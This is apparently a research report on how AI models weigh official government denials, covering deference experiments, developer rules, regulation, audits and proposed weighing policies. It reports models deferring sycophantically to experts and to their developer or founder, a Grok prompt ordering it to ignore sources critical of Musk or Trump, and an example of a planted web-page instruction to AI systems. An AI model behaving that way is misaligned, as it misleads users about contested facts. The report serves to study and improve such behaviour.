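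Results differ on whether a single direction can capture deference. Mammen and colleagues built a direction from differences in writing style between expert and novice answers. Subtracting it brought models' accuracy back towards normal when a physician gave a wrong hint. Joswin and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that study, found that the change a physician's hint produced was specific to each question. Adding that change to the same question without a hint reproduced 63% to 82% of the flips, but adding the average change reproduced 7% at most. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because one subtracted a direction and the other added one, and they built their directions from different material. Kumar and Chopra's averages worked in four of five model families, so the result may also depend on the model.

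Nguyen and colleagues also report large reductions. Their method cut one model's agreement with wrong experts from 96% to 25%, and three of the other four models were also at 24% to 25% in their best cases. But each question had four options, so a model that guessed at random would also pick the expert's answer 25% of the time. A model that ignored the expert, got 60% of questions right and spread its mistakes evenly would pick it only about 13% of the time. The agreement rate alone can't show whether the treated models were resisting the expert or guessing.

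All of these methods require access to a model's activations, which the companies behind closed models such as GPT-5.4 do not give to outsiders. An instruction in the prompt is easier to try. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked models to rate a site's reliability before revising their answers. The correlation between reliability and the size of the revision rose from about 0.03 to 0.09, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. It stayed low partly because the models' ratings agreed only moderately with the established ones, but also because the models did not follow their own ratings closely. A model may therefore rate a source as unreliable without discounting it.

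### When deference is a mistake

Models are often right to prefer government sources. A civil registry keeps records of births and has nothing to gain by changing a date. If a registry gets 99% of birth dates right and a social media user gets 80% right, then when they disagree and one of them is correct, the registry is right 96% of the time. A model that moved only from 50% to 70% in the registry's favour would give it too little weight.

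The same shift, from 50% to 70%, would be too large a response to an interior ministry's denial of deaths in its own cells. It implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, but the denial in the earlier custody example had a ratio of 1.19, which justifies going only from 50% to 54%. The ranking that Schuster and colleagues found can't show whether a model handles denials well, because the government offices in their study had no stake in the answers. The experts in the other studies had no stake either.

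High flip rates also overstate the harm of deferring to experts, because they count only questions that the model had right, where any change towards the hint is a mistake. In the DeepSeek-R1 results, a correct hint from the physician raised accuracy by 38 points and a wrong one lowered it by 36. A physician who was right half the time would therefore slightly improve the model's overall score, and real physicians presumably do better than that on medical questions. Deferring to experts is sensible if they are genuine and usually right.

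A model often can't tell whether a claim of authority is genuine. Anyone who publishes a web page can put "verified" in front of a false claim, so the word alone deserves very little weight. A real ministry's name identifies the speaker better, but when the ministry is the accused party, its name is also a reason for caution. People take such interests into account. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites a study in which people found scientific research less credible after learning that a private company or other private funder had paid for it. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) uses "vigilance" to mean adjusting belief to a speaker's trustworthiness and incentives, and suggests that sycophantic models lack it.

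None of the experiments described here included a government denying a charge against itself, and a search found none that did. Developers have released newer models since these studies, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is a reason not to assume that every model behaves alike. Most of the evidence about what happens inside models comes from those with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

Researchers could fill the gap by giving a model the same evidence about an allegation each time and changing only who denies it. The denial might come from the accused ministry, an uninvolved ministry, or an independent hospital with its own records. Half of the allegations should be true, so that a model can't score well by rejecting every denial. They could then calculate how much each denial changed the model's odds that the allegation was true, as Yao and colleagues did for professors and strangers. A model that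 changed its odds by the same factor whoever issued the denial would be ignoring the accused ministry's reason to lie.

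## What developers and governments tell assistants to do, and how assistants behave

The companies that make the main assistants publish rules for how their models should answer, and some governments regulate those answers. Either kind of rule can change how an assistant handles a government denial, whatever tendencies the model learned in training.

### What the developers' rules imply

The most direct statement about official bodies is in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train Claude. It asks Claude to be "calibrated", which means matching its confidence to the evidence, even where the result is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". In the earlier custody example, Claude could therefore answer that the two deaths probably happened, even though the ministry denies them. A calibrated model would still accept the state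 bank's denial of the scam message, because that denial is strong evidence.

Anthropic also tells Claude not to create false impressions through "selective emphasis" or technically true statements. Suppose a user asks whether the men died, and the assistant replies only that the government has denied it. The reply is true, but it suggests the newspaper was wrong. Anthropic considers deliberately vague answers dishonest too if they are meant to avoid controversy, so "accounts differ" is a poor answer when the evidence clearly favours one account.

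These rules set an aim but don't explain how to judge a denial. A model that overrates its own reasoning could cite them when it rejects a health agency that is right. They work only if the model can distinguish an agency's summary of published studies from a ministry's defence of its own conduct.

In the October 2025 version of its rules, the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to answer factual questions with "evidence-based information from reliable sources". On topics with several perspectives, it told them to give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". OpenAI issued a new version on 29 October 2026, reorganised around five values, including honesty and human agency (OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Objectivity is still the default, according to a Taiwanese news report (林, 2026, *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則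 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them "philosophically and practically similar".

Under the 2025 wording, how a model handles a denial depends a lot on whether it treats the question as factual or as one with several perspectives. Whether two men died in custody is a factual question, but a ministry's denial can make it look like the second kind, and then each side's "acceptance" counts. Where the government controls the press, most people may accept the ministry's version, which would then get more space than its evidence deserves. OpenAI's passage on objectivity also doesn't define "reliable sources", so a model might treat a ministry as reliable just because it is a ministry.

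OpenAI, by contrast, treats refusing to discuss a polarising event as a kind of agenda, because the refusal "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". Its sample answer about Tiananmen Square describes the 1989 protests and massacre and adds that China heavily censors discussion of them. OpenAI's example of a violation describes the square's parades and monuments but leaves out 1989. Tiananmen is an easier case than most denials because the evidence has been public for decades. Mowshowitz similarly thinks many of the new examples in the 2026 version have such obvious answers that they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

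xAI, the developer of Grok, publishes its system prompts, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. In May 2025 the prompt for replying to posts on X told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". For a denied news story this cuts both ways, because the ministry is an authority and the newspaper is mainstream media.

Fortune (2025) reported that by July, xAI was telling Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Read literally, the instruction doesn't apply to hospital documents or named witnesses, because they aren't viewpoints. But suppose Grok applied it to the newspaper's whole report and started by giving the report a 60% chance of being true instead of 80%. After the ministry's denial, that chance would be 56% instead of 77%. Nearly all of that difference comes from distrust of the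 newspaper rather than trust in the ministry.

xAI soon changed the prompts again. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its explanation that Grok, when asked what it thought, would search for what xAI or its founder Elon Musk had said in order "to align itself with the company". xAI added a line requiring independent analysis. The fault closely resembles deference to a ministry, with the developer as the favoured source. These wordings date from 2025, and a developer can change a prompt quickly without retraining the model.

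### What customers can change

Businesses and public bodies that build services on these models can add their own instructions. For example, an interior ministry might run a help service on its website and not want the assistant to discuss deaths in custody. Under Anthropic's rules, the ministry could tell Claude to decline such questions, but could not tell it to give false information that might deceive users.

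OpenAI lets developers choose the point of view its model takes. In one of its examples, a developer has the model argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT, where outside customisation must not introduce biases or omissions that could stop users from forming informed opinions. The same model could therefore fully discuss a story that a government denies in ChatGPT, but give only the government's side on a ministry's website.

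OpenAI gives no authority to instructions in text that a model finds through its tools. If a ministry's web page read "AI systems must describe this report as fake", the model should ignore the command. It would still have to decide how far to believe the ministry's factual claims, which is a question of source deference.

### How laws can make the official position the default

OpenAI limits how far customisation can override its rules, but it makes an exception for legal compliance. It promises to be open about significant changes it makes because of local laws, especially those that could affect fundamental human rights.

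China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". The measures also forbid false and harmful information, and content that harms the country's image. An accurate report of deaths in police custody could break the rule about the country's image.

Chinese providers can't have their models refuse every political question. In a technical document issued in February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee told providers to keep at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, including some about China's political system and image. The model may refuse no more than 5% of the second set. A provider whose model has to answer without harming the country's image will find it safest to repeat the government's position.

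Since 2022, China's regulations on recommendation algorithms have barred online news services from spreading news from organisations outside a state-defined range. An assistant that searched only approved outlets might find a ministry's denial but not the report it denies.

The American rules are much narrower. In July 2025 an executive order barred "woke" AI from federal contracts, according to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*. The order requires models that federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Truth-seeking includes admitting uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, which is good advice for handling an official denial.

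The order's enforcement creates a risk because the agency that buys a model also judges whether it complies, and can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model. A company that supplied the health department might hesitate to let its assistant contradict the CDC's rewritten page on vaccines and autism, even though the order doesn't require the assistant to agree with the page.

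A short calculation shows how strong this kind of pressure needs to be. Suppose a company must tune its assistant to answer either "true" or "false" about the custody report, which is 77% likely to be true after the denial. Misleading a user costs the company M in lost trust. Contradicting the government costs it a penalty F, whether or not the government is right. Siding with the ministry has an expected cost of 0.77M, and contradicting it costs F + 0.23M. The company therefore does better by siding with the ministry if

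F > 0.54M

A penalty that hurt a company slightly more than half as much as misleading a user would be enough to make it repeat a government denial it was unsure about. If the penalty hurt more than misleading a user, the company would repeat the denial even if it knew the denial was false. The penalty might be a fine, a lost licence or a lost contract. India's 2023 rule would have put similar pressure on platforms by threatening their safe harbour.

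### How closely models follow the rules

Models don't always follow their developers' published rules. OpenAI has scored its own models against the Spec, and its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance. That average covers many kinds of behaviour, so it doesn't show how often the models handle disputed facts correctly. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their makers' specifications, describes "significant gaps". Its example is an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic.

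In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how its models should treat false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). Denials often reach an assistant as such premises. A user who asks "Why did the newspaper invent the two deaths?" has already accepted the ministry's version, and an assistant that answers without questioning the premise accepts it too.

OpenAI's test for political bias would probably miss this kind of error. According to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, the test checks whether a model expresses political opinions of its own, amplifies a user's emotional language, or covers a contested topic one-sidedly. By OpenAI's measure, fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. But a calm answer that gave equal space to a well-documented report and an unsupported denial would pass all three checks.

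### Full Fact's trial on fresh claims

In February 2026 reporters at Full Fact, an independent British fact-checker, began asking chatbots about claims they were about to debunk. They wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models. After publishing their article, they asked again.

Over five months Full Fact identified 39 major errors, 33 before publication and 6 afterwards. More than one model could make the same error. Of the 33 found before publication, Grok was involved in 23, at least one Gemini model in 21, and ChatGPT in 9. These counts can't be turned into error rates because Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions. Gemini also had three chances to make an error on each question.

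Twenty-seven of the 33 early errors concerned a picture or video. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model accepted a fake photograph of a damaged Ryanair cabin window as real. ChatGPT mistook a video game clip for footage of Israel's missile defences.

Models often corrected their answers after a fact-check was published. All those that had been wrong about the Ryanair window did so, and Grok and a Gemini model used Full Fact's articles to correct other answers, including one about an AI-generated picture of burning ambulances. But two Gemini models kept describing an AI-generated image of the Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II mission. Grok withdrew a false quotation it had attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then claimed that he was not the mayor.

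OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the API, the channel for software developers, rather than ordinary ChatGPT, and that the reporters had supplied links to social media posts instead of the image and video files. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when it retested them. These are fair points about how well the results represent what most users see. However, Google ran its retest after Full Fact contacted it, when fact-checks were already available, so the retest can't show how the website would have responded on the first day.

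The trial contains little about government statements. One Gemini model attributed comments about flags to the City of York Council, which had not published them. Grok misread a Manchester council notice about a lease as proof that preparations for a government office had begun before an election. Both models got an official record wrong, which is a different fault from accepting a false denial.

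### The Stanford test with and without evidence

The Stanford test of 15 models, mentioned earlier, measured the effect of good sources more directly. The models had to predict which of six ratings PolitiFact had given each claim, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The researchers scored them with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each rating, it combines precision (how often the model was right when it used that rating) with recall (how many of the claims with that rating it found):

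F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The macro score is the average over the six ratings. Random guessing would score about 0.17 if all the ratings were equally common.

The Stanford Cyber Policy Center reports that models relying on what they had learned in training scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3 on a fact-checking test. These scores are low partly because the test also penalises near misses, such as choosing "False" for a claim rated "Pants on Fire". Letting models reason before answering added only 0.06 on average. Web search moderately improved the scores of OpenAI's models, but Google's models rarely found useful pages.

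The researchers then gave the models summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles. Scores more than tripled on average, and the best combination reached 0.90, up from 0.27 without the summaries. They concluded that models are limited more by a lack of the right information than by their reasoning.

This conclusion needs care when applied to denied stories, because the summaries came from the same organisation as the correct answers. The result shows that models can find a verdict in a document and apply it, but not that they can weigh evidence for themselves. If researchers replaced the summaries with PIB Fact Check's posts and marked the answers against PIB's labels, the models would probably do just as well, and they would be marked correct for calling the genuine Intelligence Bureau job notice fake.

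### Do models favour their home countries?

*Do language models favor their home countries?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, tested GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral for loyalty to governments. The models rated six world leaders from 1 to 5 on the economy, international relations, human rights and the environment. The number of responses ranged from 1,200 for DeepSeek to 10,000 for Mistral.

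DeepSeek, a Chinese model, rated China's president Xi Jinping higher than the other three did, but it rated the French president Emmanuel Macron higher than Xi and put Taiwan and Japan at the top of its country ratings. Mistral, a French model, rated Macron no higher than the other models did. Grok rated Ukraine's president Volodymyr Zelenskyy highly, contrary to Musk's stated views at the time. These ratings don't support a general rule that models favour their home governments or their owners' opinions. When DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini were tested in Chinese, their ratings of Xi and China were higher than in English, which suggests some influence from the training text.

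The researchers also found that GPT and DeepSeek agreed more with false stories flattering a leader when they viewed that leader more favourably. False attacks had less effect. GPT agreed with them much less often, and DeepSeek censored those about Xi and Macron.

This matters for denials because the reports governments deny are usually damaging. A filter that blocks attacks on leaders would stop a model from repeating a smear, but it might also stop the model from confirming a true report of wrongdoing. The user would then see much the same answer as if the model had treated the denial as true. The audit used only false attacks, so it can't show how often a filter blocks true ones.

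One of its findings may reflect developers' instructions. When asked to rate Xi, DeepSeek routinely mentioned in its written reasoning that it should avoid "sensitive topics" such as Taiwan, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, though its final answers did not bring them up. The researchers suggest that such reasoning can expose guardrails, the constraints that developers place on a model's answers. The reasoning could also come from training text in which writers treat those subjects as sensitive, so the finding is worth following up but does not prove that developers gave such instructions.

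### Telling the causes of a wrong answer apart

An assistant may wrongly call a true report false because it had no good source yet, because it found good evidence but deferred to an official denial, or because it followed an instruction to prefer the official position. The user sees the same wrong answer in all three cases, so researchers have to change one thing at a time and see whether the answer improves.

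| Change to the test | What an improvement would suggest | Where this has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the missing evidence | The assistant lacked a good source | Full Fact's repeat questions; the Stanford summaries |
| Keep the denial but remove the ministry's name | The assistant deferred to the ministry | Laboratory tests of other kinds of source, without government denials |
| Remove the instruction | The instruction caused the error | A Grok prompt that xAI reversed in 2025 |

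Full Fact's before-and-after questions support the first explanation best when a chatbot cited the new article in its corrected answer. They are weaker evidence when it gave no source, because other coverage may also have appeared by then, and chatbots can answer the same question differently each time. Some errors remained after the article was published, so putting a good source online is not always enough to correct a chatbot. The trial can't show whether those models failed to find the article or found it and did not use it.

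The Grok case is the best evidence that an instruction changed how an assistant treated sources. In February 2025 users noticed that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed that Grok had temporarily ignored such sources, blamed an employee who had not sought approval, and said the company had reversed the change (Fortune, 2025). Outsiders could identify the cause because xAI publishes its prompts, but they could not have done so if the company had trained the same preference into the model.

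None of the three audits isolates deference to an official source. The experiment proposed earlier would do this by changing only who issues the denial. None of the audits tested a Russian model or asked about a true event that a government had denied.

The causes can also overlap. A rule that limits an assistant to approved outlets also leaves it without a good source. Supplying the missing report would then correct the answer, so the problem would look like a simple gap in the search results even though the rule caused it.

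## Competing rules for weighing official denials

An assistant that answers questions about denied stories follows some rule for weighing the denials, even if nobody has written it down. It could defer to official bodies unless someone refutes them, report the denial and take no side, discount denials by a set amount for each country, or judge every denial by its own features. The two invented cases from earlier show how these rules differ. In one, a scam message says that a state bank will block customers' accounts, and this claim is about 0.2% likely to be true after a denial. In the other, a newspaper reports two deaths in police custody, and its report is still about 77% likely to be true after the interior ministry denies it.

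### Defer unless someone refutes the denial

American courts have long done something like this under the presumption of regularity. Andrew Mergen, who was a Justice Department lawyer for 33 years, defends the practice in Harvard Gazette's *Voice of DOJ experience makes case for 'deference doctrine'* (2025), mainly because it is efficient. When an agency gives a court the record behind a decision, the court accepts it as the real record unless the challenger can show a reason for doubt, so judges avoid long disputes over trivia. He also thinks most career civil servants are honest.

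An assistant has similar reasons to defer to official denials. It has to answer within seconds and can't inspect a ministry's files. Many claims that governments deny are also false. If the assistant relied on its own judgement instead, it might reject a correct health warning.

But *When Government Gets it Right* (2025), a legal paper from Harvard, explains that judges presume only that an agency has described its process and reasons truthfully, not that its decision was reasonable or lawful. As Mergen points out, government lawyers also owe the court a special duty of candour, but a press officer who calls a story fake has no comparable duty to readers.

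Judges can also stop deferring to the government. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the US Supreme Court considered the president's reasons for removing a governor of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. The majority wrote that its review was deferential but did not demand "a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free". Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court's Rejection of the "Presumption of Regularity"* interprets this as allowing judges to examine a president's motives. It also discusses a narrower reading, that the court only set a high threshold for removing a Fed governor.

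Google researchers proposed a version of deference for language models in *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023). They defined trusted source alignment as a model's tendency to agree with trusted sources when a matter is controversial or uncertain. To measure this, they asked models whether claims that fact-checkers had already rated were true. They scored each model by averaging the percentage of true claims it accepted and the percentage of false claims it rejected. Google's PaLM 2 accepted 67% of the true claims and rejected 77% of the false ones, for a score of 72%.

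The trusted sources in that study were fact-checkers certified by the IFCN, which doesn't admit organisations whose editorial work a state controls. The proposal therefore doesn't support deferring to a ministry. The paper also concedes that the choice of trusted sources should ideally reflect a consensus among publishers instead of one organisation's certificate.

Deference gives the right answer about the bank scam. For the custody report, the result depends on what counts as refuting the ministry. If the assistant accepted the denial until the report was at least 95% likely to be true, it would tell users that the deaths did not happen, and in cases like this one it would be wrong about three times in four. To reach 95%, reporters would need further evidence that was 5.6 times as likely if the men had died in custody as if they had not. The best evidence is probably in the police registers,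 which reporters can't see.

Human rights bodies put the burden of proof on the government when only the authorities know what happened to someone in custody. The European Court of Human Rights applies "strong presumptions of fact" in these cases and expects the authorities to provide a convincing explanation. The UN Human Rights Committee presumes that the state is responsible for a death in custody unless a proper investigation shows otherwise. In one case, it noted that the government had given no evidence for its claim that a detainee, Ms Muradova, killed herself. These rules decide legal responsibility and don't measure how often ministries lie, but an assistant can adopt their reasoning that whoever holds the records should have to produce them.

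### Report the denial and take no side

Wikipedia's biographies of living persons policy gives the example of a politician who denies an affair that several major newspapers have reported. The article should say that the newspapers alleged an affair, not that one took place, and it should include the denial.

Some Wikipedia editors would leave out obviously self-serving denials. They cite Mandy Rice-Davies's 1963 response to Lord Astor's denial that he had had an affair with her: "well he would, wouldn't he?" Wikipedia's "Mandy Rice-Davies does not apply" essay, an opinion piece and not official policy, argues for including such denials. If an article omits a denial, readers tend to assume that the accused person never issued one and that the accusation is true. Some people also admit an accusation or decline to comment, so a denial isn't automatic. Editors can keep a denial in proportion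 by giving more space to the evidence.

These are good arguments for mentioning a denial, but they don't show that an assistant should only mention it. In one of the essay's examples, an article explains in a paragraph how a camera caught someone committing a crime, then adds "she denies it". Few readers would think the evidence was evenly balanced.

Wikipedia's caution is also meant to protect living people, whom its policy presumes innocent until a court convicts them. This purpose applies only partly to governments. An assistant should avoid calling a named police officer a killer based on one newspaper report, but a ministry has no similar claim to protection, so the assistant can still say that the deaths probably happened.

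Neutrality does the most harm in the bank case, where a customer who reads "the message says your account will be blocked, and the government denies this" may still follow the scammer's link. In the custody case, a neutral answer hides that the evidence favours the newspaper, and the ministry only has to post one sentence to get that answer. The policy works best when there is little evidence on either side, as in the earlier example of a minister who denies one unnamed source's story about an arms dealer.

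### Set a discount for each country

Wikipedia's editors treat some state media roughly this way. The *Perennial sources list* gives Chinese, Russian and Iranian state outlets as examples of "deprecated" sources, which editors should generally avoid. It also names Newsmax, an American channel, and The Sun, a British tabloid, so deprecation doesn't depend on nationality. Wikipedia's "State media and Wikipedia" essay urges particular caution about outlets under authoritarian governments, but it tells editors to assess each outlet separately, name it in the text and look for independent confirmation.

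A fixed discount is consistent, since a well-written press release can't change it. Outsiders can also read the list of discounts and object to it. A fixed discount may also suit current models better than judging every source afresh, because Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models hardly distinguished reliable news sites from unreliable ones.

A single discount for every subject will be wrong for some of them. Suppose an assistant used the average ratios from the earlier comparison of countries, 4.75 for the one with a lively press and 1.19 for the one without. In the first country, a denial would lower the probability of the custody report from 80% to 46%, although the interior ministry's record justifies lowering it only to 77%. In the second, the assistant would be right about the custody report but would still give the bank scam an 8.6% chance of being true.

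The US Justice Department's recent troubles show how distrust can spread from one subject to another. *Losing Trust in Justice Dept., Judges Call Out Its Lawyers' Behavior* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026) describes rulings that accused government lawyers of withholding information and making claims contradicted by the facts, often in immigration cases. The department has defended its lawyers. Mergen fears that judges will begin to doubt the department in the "boring" cases that make up most of its work. Some doubt should carry over, because the same leaders oversee both kinds of case. But a lie about a deportation flight is weak evidence that the department has misdescribed a building permit file.

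Nobody has a reliable figure for such a discount either. Just Security's *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025) initially counted more than 35 cases in which courts distrusted the government's information. The count had reached 90 by March 2026, according to Just Security's *What the Presumption of Regularity's Erosion Means for Challenges to Executive Action*. A list of such cases can't show what share of the government's statements were false.

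### Judge each denial by its features

Under the last policy, a model weighs a denial by considering how much the issuer would lose if the claim were true, whether a lie on the subject would soon come out, whether the denial includes evidence, how accurate the office has been on similar claims, and whether outsiders can check the denial.

The bank's denial does well on nearly all of them, but the interior ministry's does badly because the ministry is the accused party, holds the registers and has published nothing.

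Intelligence analysts already use a version of this approach, the Admiralty Code, which dates from the 1940s. They grade a source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for a source they can't judge. Separately, they grade the information from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), with 6 if they can't judge its truth. An analyst could therefore give a B to a ministry with a good record but a 5 to its denial of the custody deaths, because hospital documents and witnesses contradict the denial.

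In practice, people do not always keep the two grades separate. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) tested how 74 intelligence analysts and 175 other people used them. Analysts gave the source's grade more weight than the information's when asked how trustworthy a piece of information was, but not when asked how accurate it was. If models behave similarly, a developer should have them estimate how likely it is that the deaths occurred, rather than how trustworthy the denial is.

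The code also has a weakness, because it gives each source a single letter for its overall past performance. An assistant should instead grade each source separately on each subject.

Courts could apply the same idea to agencies' decisions. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program proposes that judges trust an agency's account when the decision shows the features of well-functioning government, and consider withholding that trust when it doesn't. This keeps the efficiency Mergen values without extending the same trust to decisions made irregularly.

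| Policy | Bank scam after the denial | Custody report after the denial |
|---|---|---|
| Defer unless refuted | False | False |
| Take no side | No verdict | No verdict |
| Country discount, ratio of 4.75 | 2.3% likely | 46% likely |
| Country discount, ratio of 1.19 | 8.6% likely | 77% likely |
| Judge by features | 0.2% likely | 77% likely |

The last row looks perfect only because the example supplies the right ratios, which a real assistant would have to estimate. An assistant that overrated the interior ministry and used a ratio of 4 would put the custody report at 50%, much worse than the result from the stricter country discount. The case for judging by features is that the errors are easier to find and correct, because the assistant can state which feature led it to trust or doubt the denial.

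### The custody report as new evidence arrives

Suppose the interior ministry says that police released the two men alive and that the men died later. The information ministry repeats this. The government then publishes autopsy records from its own doctors, which put both deaths a day after the release. Finally, outside doctors examine the bodies and the original photographs.

The information ministry relied on the interior ministry, so its statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the estimate. If the health ministry had instead checked its own hospital's admission books, its denial might justify a ratio of 2, which would lower the probability that the report is true from 77% to 63%.

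If the government would release autopsy records like these for 40% of the false reports it denies and 10% of the true ones, the ratio is 4, and the probability that the report is true falls to 46%. The ratio is a rough estimate, and values from 2 to 10 would put the probability between 63% and 25%, so "unclear" fairly describes most of that range.

If the newspaper was wrong, we assume the outside doctors support the official times of death in 80% of cases, dispute them in 5% and can't tell in 15%. If the newspaper was right, we assume those figures are 10%, 70% and 20%.

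| Latest evidence | Ratio | Chance the report is true | What an assistant could write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper report | – | 80% | "Two men probably died in police custody, according to a newspaper that cites hospital documents and named witnesses. The interior ministry has not yet responded." |
| Interior ministry's denial | 1.19 | 77% | "Two men probably died in police custody, according to hospital documents and named witnesses. The interior ministry says they died after their release, but it has published no records." |
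| Information ministry's denial | 1 | 77% | "Hospital documents and named witnesses indicate that two men probably died in police custody. Two ministries deny it, but the second only repeated the first." |
| Government autopsy records | 4 | 46% | "It is unclear whether the men died in custody, as witnesses say, or a day after their release, as government autopsy records indicate. No outside doctor has checked those records." |
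| Outside doctors confirm | 8 | 10% | "The men probably died after police released them, because outside doctors who examined the bodies agree with the official autopsies. A newspaper had reported, from hospital documents and witnesses, that they died in custody." |
| Outside doctors dispute | 0.07 | 92% | "The men very probably died in police custody, because outside doctors found that the official autopsies put the deaths too late. The interior ministry still denies it." |

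The last two rows are alternatives, and both start from a probability of 46%. If the doctors dispute the autopsies, the report becomes more likely to be true than it was before the denial, because a government with a true account would seldom publish records that outside doctors reject. If the doctors can't tell, the probability rises to 53%, and the assistant should keep its previous answer but add that the outside examination was inconclusive.

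The weight of the doctors' support depends heavily on how much they could see. If they read only the published pages, they might endorse a careful forgery half the time. Their support would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.6 instead of 8, and the report would still be 34% likely. An assistant should therefore check what "independently confirmed" means before repeating it.

Withholding the autopsies would also be evidence that the newspaper was right. On the same assumptions, the government publishes nothing for 60% of the false reports it denies and 90% of the true ones. If it has had time to release the records and hasn't, the chance that the report is true rises from 77% to 83%.

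In a similar real case, Agit Salman died after police in Adana, Turkey, detained him in 1992. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Salman v. Turkey*, he was a 45-year-old taxi driver with no history of heart problems. The European Commission of Human Rights, which investigated the facts, asked a forensic scientist in Australia for an opinion and did not report until March 1999. According to Human Rights Guide, officials had not properly documented the first autopsy, and the court found that torture during interrogation had killed him. In such a case, an assistant may have to answer "unclear" for years, and it should not shift towards the ministry's version just because no new evidence has appeared.

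### Objections to judging denials by their features

Every policy gives official statements some weight, and deference gives all governments the top grade, so a company cannot avoid grading governments. Some people would object that a private company has no business doing this, and they have a point about published rankings, which would be political acts and would invite governments to retaliate. Models also already rate some sources above others. Schuster and colleagues found that models ranked government sources above newspapers, and *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models which read images have built-in estimates of how credible particular news brands are.

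Using an outside rating agency doesn't remove the problem. *Brand-as-Memory* compares its models with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, which it describes as contested and centred on the English-speaking world. A company can weaken the objection by grading individual denials, publishing the questions it uses and letting outsiders test the results.

A second worry is that case-by-case judgement can hide bias, because a model that favours one government can always find a feature that excuses that government's denial. A fixed list makes the bias visible to anyone who reads it. This is the best reason to prefer a country discount, and the only way to answer it is to measure how an assistant that judges by features treats different governments.

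Others fear that doubting official denials feeds conspiracy theories. Wang and Huang's experiment gives them some support, since people who saw one false denial exposed became less willing to believe the next. But conspiracy theories usually fail because they were very unlikely to begin with, not because an official denied them. If a claim has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being true, a worthless denial leaves that chance unchanged. The danger is in how an assistant words its answer. "They would say that" applies equally to true and false denials, so it is no evidence about the claim, whereas "Hospital documents and witnesses support the report" gives the user a reason they can check.

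Finally, governments would study any published rule and try to satisfy it. If assistants gave more weight to denials backed by autopsy records, more ministries would forge such records. Suppose the government began to publish these records for 30% of true reports instead of 10%. Their ratio would fall from 4 to 1.3. After their release, the custody report would be 72% likely to be true, but an assistant still using the old ratio would estimate 46%.

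The features that are hardest to fake therefore deserve the most weight. A ministry can easily add a precise time to a false statement or copy the look of an official notice, and *Brand-as-Memory* warns that people could exploit models' trust in familiar sources to pass off false content as credible. Letting outside doctors choose the tissue samples is much riskier for a lying government. If a published rule persuades a government to allow such checks, it has served its purpose, because the government's denials become more informative.

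### A country-swap test for bias

Researchers could test for hidden bias by changing only which government issues the denial. They would write a report about two deaths in custody, with invented victims and an invented town, and set versions of it in India, Norway, Russia, the United States and a country that doesn't exist. The hospital documents, the witnesses and the wording of the denial would stay the same.

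For each country, the model would estimate how likely the report is to be true, first without the denial and then with it. Dividing the odds before the denial by the odds after it gives the ratio the model has in effect assigned to that government.

Asking for both estimates matters because the country's name may change the first one. A model might reasonably think that deaths in custody are more common in some countries, and that belief is unrelated to how it treats denials.

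Suppose a denial lowers a model's probability that an allegation is true from 80% to 60% in one country and from 80% to 76% in another. The odds fall by factors of about 2.7 and 1.3. The first government's record may justify the larger factor, so the difference alone isn't evidence of bias. If both governments' records on custody deaths justify a factor between 1.2 and 1.5, the model gives the first government's denial too much weight. If the first government's record instead justifies a factor of 2.5 to 3, and the second's still justifies 1.2 to 1.5, the model has weighed both denials correctly. A model that applied the same factor to every government could fail this test, because their records may differ.

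Small changes in wording could outweigh these differences. In the Google study, PaLM 2 accepted 67% of true claims when the question was neutral, but only 56% when it began "I saw something today that claimed". When the researchers asked it to explain why a claim was true, it accepted more than 80% of the false ones. That model is long out of date, but researchers should still use the same set of phrasings for every country and repeat the test in several languages. They should also run it with bank scams, where a good model would give nearly every government a high ratio.

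The hardest part is working out how much weight each government's record justifies giving its denials. Researchers would need a sample of custody reports that outside evidence, such as a court's findings or an exhumation, later confirmed or refuted. They would then count how often the government had denied the true reports and the false ones. Counting only exposed lies would make a country with independent courts and a free press look worse than one that hides all its lies. For many countries the sample would be small, so the record would justify a wide range of weights. The test could then catch only large errors, such as a model changing its assessment of a well-documented report from probably true to probably false because of one government's bare denial.
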